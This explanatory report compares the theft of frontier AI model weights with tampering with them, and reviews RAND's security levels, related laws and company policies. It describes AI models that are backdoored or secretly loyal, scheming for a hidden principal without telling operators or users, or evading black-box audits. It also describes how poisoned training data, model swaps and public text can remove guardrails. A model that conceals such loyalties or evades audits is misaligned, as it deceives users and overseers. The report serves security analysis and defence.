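# Comparing the Risks of Tampering with Frontier AI Models and of Stealing Them

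## What theft and tampering of model weights are

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to users. An attacker who gains access to the weights can steal them by copying them out of the developer's control, which security specialists also call exfiltration, or tamper with the model by changing what it does. Tampering covers any unauthorised or secret change to a model, including one made by corrupting its training. Both threats are most serious for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and especially for closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

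### Where the weights sit and who can touch them

Model weights are expensive to produce. In its study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights of models of that class are stored as a set of files, terabytes in size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, describes weights as discrete digital objects that a developer can isolate, unlike research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Running the finished model is cheap. Anyone who has the files needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process).

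A developer never has just one copy. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection:

- the training run itself
- the research environment, where staff study and adjust trained models
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the public service, which customers reach through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

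Other copies also accumulate around these settings: backups, checkpoints (weights saved at one point in training or release), and duplicates that a researcher meant to delete. RAND warns that stray copies often have weaker protection than the main one and are sometimes forgotten.

Different systems and people need different access to the weights. On the training cluster, software rewrites the weights at every step. A saved checkpoint in storage should never change. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, have to read the weights but have no reason to alter them. Customers only send and receive text, so they need neither kind of access. It is harder to decide how much access staff should have. At the third of its five grades of protection, RAND would let no authorised user read the weights directly. People would work through restricted software. At most 100 could run their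 own code under a limit on output, 50 could have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Read access and write access

Information security has three goals: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nothing changes without authority) and availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality. A hidden change to the model violates integrity, as does a change to its training data or to the machines that train and run it. Flooding a data centre with traffic until the service fails violates availability.

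A thief needs read access to the weights and a way to move a very large amount of data out. The size of the weights helps the defender by making them slow to move. One of RAND's examples is a server that lets approved researchers run any code but returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. RAND cautions that a compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief, and advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. A tenth of a terabyte would still take nearly three decades.

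Such a limit does not prevent tampering, because a tamperer sends data in. Tampering requires either write access to the weights or influence over the training that produces them, and it can take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers, who found that 250 malicious documents could plant hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that those documents contained about 287,000 tokens, or roughly 215,000 words. The models were far smaller than frontier systems, so the result is only suggestive for the largest ones.

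### Three routes to a changed model

An attacker can edit the weights, swap them, or corrupt the training.

Editing means changing the weights in place. Banerjee and Aarne give this route low priority because it tends to leave traces, but their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude. Those examples are weak evidence that a careful edit, which keeps the model's general performance intact, would also leave traces.

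In a model swap, the attacker replaces the genuine weights with a separately prepared version of the model. Banerjee, writing alone in an earlier post, points out that a swap bypasses every protection on the developer's training data. He favours provenance as the remedy, meaning a verifiable record of how a model was made and of every change to it since. In practice, the developer cryptographically signs each checkpoint and regularly compares the model in service with a reference hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anything in the file changes. This check does not work during training, because the weights are supposed to change and so have no stable fingerprint.

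Corrupting a model's training usually means poisoning, which is planting harmful examples in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoning as the main route. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it public, so an outsider can plant material without access to the company. The outsider cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to "spray and pray". In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller and mostly private datasets, so an attacker normally needs inside access, which also allows more precision. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, makes the same distinction and doubts that pre-training poison could instil anything more complex than a simple trigger.

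One real case has already become a standard example, though accounts of it differ. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee's earlier post described a different model, xAI's Grok 4. It had absorbed so many of Pliny's posts on X that mentioning his name was enough to remove its guardrails. Banerjee called this an accident and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. In both accounts, whatever Pliny intended, public text reached a production model and changed how it behaved.

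### Sabotage and subversion

Tampering also differs by aim. Model sabotage degrades a model by making it less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, although Banerjee notes that some damage could worsen performance on real work without affecting test results.

Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying kind of subversion. It could do widespread harm, but it appears in every conversation on the subject, so an evaluator can find it by asking about it.

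A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A coding model might write subtly insecure software when the surrounding files suggest a US government project, and good software everywhere else. Banerjee describes the trade-off an attacker faces in choosing a trigger. One that fires in all American code reaches many victims, but testers will probably run into it before release. Using an obscure phrase as the trigger makes the backdoor hard to detect, but then it affects almost nobody unless the attacker can also plant the phrase where they want the backdoor to activate.

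Secret loyalties rank highest among the forms of tampering. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal may be a state, a company executive or some other powerful person. In the sophisticated form that most concerns Banerjee and Aarne, the model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal across many situations, adapting its behavior to each. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this. They also argue that a sophisticated loyalty differs from a backdoor more in the model's ability than in the method of attack, so the same poisoning might produce a crude bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming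 in a strong one.

Other researchers draw the boundary less sharply. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to push users towards extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. The models behaved as ordinary assistants the rest of the time, so their loyalty had something very like a trigger. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes such mixtures with two scales. The first covers when the model acts, from only on a narrow trigger to whenever it judges that it should, with the model judging this continuously. The second covers what it does, from a single fixed action to whatever it thinks will help. These scales fit the experiments better than Banerjee and Aarne's ladder, though the ladder is easier to remember.

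### What does not count as theft

Weights can leak without a planned theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A simple mistake can expose as much data as a model's weights contain. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential files through a badly configured access token. Leaked weights are as hard to recover as stolen ones, but no attacker chose the target or the timing.

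Distillation imitates a model's abilities without taking its weights. Someone sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND covers this threat along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through extraction. Opinions among the experts RAND interviewed ranged from full extraction being very easy to it being obviously infeasible.

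After a developer deliberately releases a model's weights openly, there is no value in guarding particular copies, as RAND observes. But the integrity of a copy still matters to whoever downloads and runs it.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights is RAND's, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop one grade of attacker, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions of those grades. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and SL2 a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, as well as insiders with less money but legitimate access. SL4 should stop a standard operation by a leading state agency, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable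 states, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The scale measures only resistance to theft, because RAND limited its study to that threat. A few of its measures would also help against tampering. At SL3, for instance, developers compare their security software with a trusted master copy, and RAND says they could use the same method to check the integrity of the wider system. But a customer cannot tell from a developer's SL rating whether anyone has altered the model.

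### One company, two attacks

Take an invented company, Northmere, which sells a coding assistant to banks and government departments. An attacker has got hold of an engineer's account.

Suppose the attacker wants a copy of the weights. The attacker only needs to read them from wherever they are stored, perhaps on a storage server or in a checkpoint left over from an old research project. The attacker must then transfer the files to machines they control, which will be slow if Northmere limits outgoing traffic. Northmere's own weights remain intact, its service keeps running, and its customers get the same answers as before. But Northmere has lost its exclusive hold on the model and can no longer control who uses it, because someone else can now run the assistant with no monitoring and no account to suspend.

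Suppose instead that the attacker wants a changed model, and that Northmere is preparing its next version. The attacker alters a small part of the post-training data and leaves, taking nothing. Northmere's own engineers run the training, and the new model passes the company's release process and goes to the inference servers. The company still has all its files under the right names, but the newest one is not the model it believes it made. Checkpoints from before the change are still sound, but the company can rely on them only if it can tell which ones they are. Most customers notice nothing, because the assistant works well. One government department, whose projects happen to contain the trigger, receives flawed code and uses it.

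To swap or edit the model, the attacker in this story would leave the training data alone and write to the location from which the servers load the weights. If the goal were sabotage, the story would instead end with the assistant becoming slower or less capable, customers complaining, and some leaving for a competitor.

A thief no longer needs Northmere after copying the weights, but an attacker who tampers with them needs the company to keep selling the altered model, because its customers are either the target or a way to reach the target.

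### The question of priority

Suppose Northmere can hire one more security engineer. She could restrict the traffic that leaves the weight servers, or she could build signed records for every checkpoint and dataset. The argument over how to rank theft and tampering is about where to add effort like hers, which is a different question from which attack would be worse. An extra engineer may reduce risk more by working on a lesser danger that nobody is working on than by joining a large team that is already working on a greater one.

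Banerjee and Aarne rely partly on this reasoning. RAND's framework covers confidentiality, and paying customers complain about outages when availability fails, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no comparable guidance. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* likewise urges developers to treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem and not to automatically trust anyone with access to it, including executives. The answer depends not only on neglect but also on how likely each attack is, how much harm it would do, and how much one engineer could achieve against it with existing tools. Some of her work would hinder both thieves and tamperers, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Timing also matters, because a thief can use a stolen model as soon as the copy is complete, whereas Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing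 catastrophic data poisoning* holds that poisoning attacks could become truly catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than today.

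## Why security guidance for AI developers has centred on theft

The best-known guidance on protecting model weights, a 2024 RAND study, deals only with theft. RAND deliberately limited the study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier models' weights, identified 38 attack vectors (distinct methods of reaching the weights) within that scope, and built its five security levels around them. Most of the laws, commitments and company policies from the same years also put theft first, although several briefly mention tampering.

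### How RAND set its scope

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups specialises in poisoned training data or hidden behaviour. But the acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both known for their work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, so RAND could have asked them about corrupted models if it had wanted to cover the subject.

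To compile its list of attacks, RAND looked for evidence that each method had already worked against real digital systems. When it found none, it kept the method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several vouched for cases that were not public. Experts then rated how feasible each method would be for each grade of attacker, and RAND took a rough average. These ratings are informed opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

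RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, weights are the product of everything expensive about training a model (the computing power, the data and the improvements in method), so anyone who copies them avoids those costs. Second, weights are easier to guard than the other parts of the system. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer doesn't have exclusive control of it. Weights are much larger than the architecture, and most people who work with a model don't need unrestricted read access to them.

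Both reasons are about confidentiality. A developer cannot make the public internet confidential, but it can still look for planted material in the text it has collected and check that nobody has changed its copy. RAND's argument therefore justifies leaving training data out of a study of confidentiality, but it gives no reason to think that integrity matters less.

In its chapter on scope, RAND acknowledges the importance of protecting a model's integrity and availability, preventing misuse of legitimate APIs, and planning for the aftermath of a theft. RAND says it left these topics out because AI security is a large field and it had to narrow its focus.

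### The follow-up on algorithmic secrets

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on follow-up interviews and a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined a second set of five levels. A developer can aim for different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

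The main addition is the human side of security. The experts thought that attacks that exploit people, or a developer's weak management of its staff, were highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. An employee can give away an important idea at a conference or a party without copying a file. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it.

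According to the study, stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication would have gained no model, but could have made all its later models more useful. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

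Like RAND's original report, the follow-up discusses integrity only where it affects confidentiality, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are mainly concerned that leaked insights would let adversaries copy or build on frontier models. RAND therefore covered a wider range of assets but the same range of threats. Tampering matters for these assets too, because many insights exist as training code, and someone who secretly alters that code could affect every model the developer trains with it.

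### What commitments and laws cover

The US government's first major agreement with AI companies treated weights as property. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published in July, companies promised to protect unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". They would limit access to staff who needed it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an environment secure enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The text does not mention changes to the weights, and its commitment on provenance covers only the audio and images that models generate. Eight more companies signed up in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

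Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was broader. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models, provisionally those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected them, and what protections they had "taken to assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". The clause on training comes before the one on weights, so the drafters plainly had tampering in mind. But the order required companies only to describe their protections and set no standard for them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as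 defunct.

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) has much more detailed security requirements. The European Commission says that the safety and security chapter, its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In it, companies commit to security that keeps the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. An appendix sets out 25 objectives, many of which concern copying. These include a register of every device that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, and limits on how much data can leave. Only one objective, listed under insider threats, refers to tampering with a model, and it calls for companies to check training data for signs of interference. Another requires background checks on anyone who might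 gain read or write access to unreleased weights, which would help against both theft and tampering.

One exemption in the code reflects its focus on theft. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but it makes much less sense for tampering. Suppose Northmere, the invented company from the previous section, sells a model that the code covers, and a rival then publishes the weights of a better one. Banks and government departments would still depend on Northmere's assistant, but the code would no longer require Northmere to check its training data for tampering.

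California's law treats tampering and theft the most evenly. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, their modification and their exfiltration in a single definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. The law also requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification" or transfer. However, the definition covers access, modification or theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under this definition, nor would a developer whose weights were stolen without anyone being injured.

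The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access and escape of the weights, but did not mention modification. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original wording is therefore better evidence of how legislators first understood the danger than of what developers must now report.

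The security provisions in AI companies' own early policies were also mainly about theft. RAND describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, as documents that match safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic defined its security standards largely by which attackers they should stop from stealing weights, and OpenAI's first framework called for tighter security against exfiltration as models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, also presented its security measures as protection against exfiltration. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the early wording does not establish how they address tampering today.

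| Document | Status | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Covers "unsanctioned release" of weights | Not mentioned |
| Executive Order 14110 in the Federal Register, 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | Reports on possession and protection of weights | Reports on the integrity of training |
| RAND, 2024 | Guidance | The whole scope | Called important, but left out |
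| European Commission code, 2025 | Voluntary | Named in the main security commitment | Checks on training data, under insider threats |
| California Legislature, SB 53, 2025 | Law | Named | Modification of weights named |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Guidance | Theft and leakage of know-how | Only where it affects confidentiality |

The texts that address tampering cover different methods. California's wording fits an attacker who edits or swaps the weights. It fits poisoning less well, because in poisoning the developer's own authorised training changes the weights. The European code and the revoked American order deal with corrupted training, but neither specifically mentions changes to finished weights.

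### What researchers already knew

Researchers had studied tampering with machine learning for years before any of these documents appeared. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed that corrupted training examples could make a standard type of classifier less accurate. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a road-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which made the classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign. Banerjee and Aarne cite a more recent study of 24 language models, in which Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

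Official bodies had also organised this knowledge. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that lists poisoning as one of the main types and distinguishes attacks on integrity from those on availability and privacy. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. RAND drew on both but did not organise its own list around MITRE's frameworks. It explained that this was partly so it could concentrate on protecting weights from theft. This is good evidence that RAND knew about the wider range of attacks and chose to focus on theft.

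Some practical guidance did address tampering. Executive Order 14110 told NIST to extend its advice on secure software development to generative AI. NIST's resulting document, published in July 2024, recommends protecting training data and weights from unauthorised changes and checking data for signs of poisoning. It lists good practices, but it has no scale that would let a developer say which grade of attacker its training pipeline could withstand. In that respect, Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework is still fair.

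Academic papers do not provide such a scale either, because they typically test whether a given amount of poison changes a particular model. A head of security needs to know which attackers could get the poison in, which controls would stop them, and how much those controls would cost. RAND answered questions of this kind for theft.

### The fear of proliferation

The best-documented explanation for the focus on theft is that people in charge of security thought about powerful models as arms-control specialists think about weapons. In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held the weights of the company's Claude model. He said that outsiders often assumed the reason was intellectual property, but that Anthropic was much more concerned about non-proliferation. Sella Nevo, who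 led RAND's study and ran a RAND centre whose work included reducing biological threats, gave the same outlet a similar reason. He was not worried about the models of the day, but thought it plausible that within two years models would matter greatly to national security, for instance because someone might use them to develop biological weapons.

Proliferation is about how many parties have something dangerous and whether anyone can take it back. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, explained in its work on open-weight models that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw access or moderate how people use them, and users can keep sharing copies after a website removes the files. The same is true of stolen weights. Tampering does not increase the number of parties who hold a model, so someone who measures danger by counting holders will not see it as a danger.

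Critics of this outlook also argued mostly about who should have access to weights. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium". William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was too late to worry about leaks because open-source developers were catching up quickly. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that there was still little evidence of how much risk openly released models added. Nobody quoted in the article, on either side, discussed what would happen if someone secretly altered a closed frontier model. The article quoted Executive Order 14110's requirement to report on the protection of weights but left out its clause on the integrity of training.

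Clinton's and Nevo's statements are strong evidence of their own organisations' priorities, but they do not show that every company reasoned the same way. Neither man said he had considered tampering and ranked it lower.

### Property and national rivalry

Companies also have a well-documented commercial reason to protect weights. The White House commitments call for security consistent with how companies protect their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. RAND states that companies have always had a commercial motive for securing their models, and presents national security as an additional motive. Clinton's denial that property was Anthropic's main concern deserves some caution, since a company may prefer to describe its security in terms of public safety. But he was speaking about priorities in his own department, and he did not deny that the weights were valuable.

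This interest may not explain the neglect of tampering, because a company whose model turned out to serve a foreign government would lose customers too. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have reputational reasons to prevent such failures. A more plausible guess is that theft was easier to agree on because weights could be treated as property. Lawyers, investors and officials already had rules for trade secrets and could apply them to weights without first deciding what counted as a tampered model. This remains conjecture, since no company or official has given it as the reason.

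Rivalry with China appears more clearly in recent documents than in early ones. The White House commitments do not mention it, and RAND's two reasons for choosing weights concern cost and feasibility. By 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were describing access to algorithmic insights as a key factor in great-power competition. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests with reportedly about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The comparison is uncertain because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the case to show how much good techniques can help a country with fewer chips, and do not present it as a case of theft.

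In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" part of the US government's stated policy on AI (Federal Register advance copy, 2026). International rivalry has therefore probably reinforced the focus on theft, but it appears too late in the documents to explain convincingly how that focus began. It is also an equally good reason to worry about tampering. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American coding assistant.

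### Clearer goals and established roles

Preventing theft also gives a security team a clearer goal than preventing tampering. To keep the weights from leaving, the team can count copies, limit outgoing data and hire outsiders to try to break in. It is harder to tell whether a model is free of tampering, because its behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data and there may be no trustworthy version to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to ordinary software, whereas poison becomes part of what a model has learned.

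RAND's preference for a tractable problem partly supports this explanation. However, RAND called weights easier to keep secret than architecture and training data, and did not compare theft with tampering. Some integrity goals are also clear, such as confirming that the model in service matches the approved checkpoint. The difficulty of defining success may explain why guidance contains little about poisoned training, but it cannot explain why the European code, which specifies encryption strength in bits, does not list such a check.

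Another possible explanation is that companies leave model behaviour to alignment and safety teams, and expect security teams to protect files and networks. The structure of several documents fits this idea. The White House commitments put tests of model behaviour under safety and the protection of weights under security. The European Commission code also has separate commitments for the two, and lists the filtering of training data as a safety measure. Its example is data that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, which can happen without an attacker. A poisoned dataset does not clearly belong to either team, because it is a security breach whose only symptom may be bad behaviour. Still, a document's headings are weak evidence of how a company divides its work. No one responsible for these texts has said that tampering was missing because it belonged to another team, so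 this explanation too is conjecture.

The influence of RAND's own report is easier to trace. RAND wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared way to talk about security, so that decisions affecting the public would not depend on one security team's private view. The European code cites the report as an example of guidance that companies can refer to when describing their protections, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused its levels and five-step method. Reusing the report saved work and made comparisons easier, but also carried over a scale designed only for theft.

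Finally, theft was the more immediate danger when this guidance took shape, which could by itself explain why a security chief in 2023 would have put it first. Frontier weights had already leaked, and RAND could cite real intrusions of the kind that might expose more. Even Banerjee and Aarne concede that attackers are unlikely to spend heavily on sabotaging models at current levels of capability, though they expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons and critical infrastructure.

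## The case for putting theft first

People who put theft first argue mainly that the developer loses control of a stolen copy. The thief gains the abilities of a leading model without the developer's restrictions or the expense of training it.

### Misuse without oversight

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the argument most carefully in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They compare a stolen model to an open-weight one. In both cases, whoever holds the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot see what it does afterwards. A company that plans to publish its weights can prepare by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, giving auditors full access beforehand, or releasing the model to small groups first, but a company that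 plans to keep its weights private may have done none of this. Theft could therefore bring the dangers of open release "potentially without any of the mitigations", and a thief has no commercial reputation to protect.

Some protection would survive a theft. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the stolen model will not have learned it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later. But many controls on a closed model work only while the developer runs it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, automated classifiers and bans on users among them. Refusal training stays in the stolen weights, but anyone who holds them can often reverse it easily. The House Homeland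 Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that stripping the safeguards from one recent open model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

A thief could remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added such safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would provide that help.

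Criminals already want models that nobody supervises. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee cites press reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. These cases are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence for guarding closed models, since the attackers used software that anyone can download.

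Two differences in how the models could be misused support ranking theft above tampering. An altered model does harm mainly through the developer's own service, but a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Thieves can also already benefit from stealing today's models, while the scheming loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne fear most would require more capable ones.

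### Khanna's letters

At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Reuters saw the letters and reported, in Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences.

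Khanna argued that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole an advanced model's weights, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. He added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

Republicans had asked similar questions in the spring. In April, Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. Earlier that month, at a House hearing, Khanna asked witnesses whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced AI. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats) records their answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called distillation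 a major issue but put access to computing power "up there" with it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to model weights, and said the United States could not protect them if the Chinese Communist Party decided to take them.

The letters and the testimony are better evidence of how seriously Washington takes theft than of how likely it is. At the end of 2025 there was still no confirmed public case. Mahmood's pessimism does fit the technical assessments, however. RAND considered its highest security level out of reach in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues expect some critical measures, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. Khanna's request is also broader than his argument because it covers illegal access of any kind, so a complete answer would include an intruder who had altered a model and copied nothing.

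### What a thief still needs

A stolen model is useless until someone runs it, which requires enough AI chips to hold its weights in memory. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At one byte, half of that memory would remain free for computation. Developers of closed models seldom publish their sizes, but RAND's figure of terabytes implies that running one would take several eight-chip servers, which a well-funded criminal group could rent.

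Small-scale use is cheap too. AISI tested models on simulated attacks on a company network, and a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 at list price with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A government that wanted thousands of copies working at once on research or software would need a data centre. A shortage of chips therefore weakens the argument about national advantage much more than the argument about misuse.

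Engineering skill is a higher barrier for small groups. The thief needs the architecture as well as the weights, and the developer may have written its software for chips the thief does not own, such as Google's TPUs. A state laboratory could probably rebuild whatever was missing, but an amateur who found the files on a badly protected server probably could not. The amateur might instead wait for someone more skilled to package the model for ordinary users.

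The thief also receives no updates, so the stolen copy falls behind as the developer improves its model. This matters less to a thief who can train models. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own page for the model, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled the older model's results on tests of exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. If those figures are right, a competent laboratory could improve a stolen model well beyond the version it copied, while other thieves would have to steal again to get a better one.

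### Cheaper substitutes for theft

Theft matters less if a would-be thief can get a nearly equivalent model without breaking in. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that a newly released model adds to the danger from models already available. For theft, this is the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best open model, which has been shrinking.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In its 2025 data, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Newer tests suggest a shorter lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, then four months old. In written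 testimony in April 2026, Mahmood estimated that China's best models were about seven months behind America's.

AISI measured hacking separately, with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier. In the other test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, in 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. For most of 2025, AISI had found that open models lagged by six to ten months, so they have been catching up in hacking, though its tests do not cover other abilities.

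Distillation is another way for rival laboratories to avoid a break-in. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House's science office accused mostly China-based actors of running distillation campaigns through proxy accounts.

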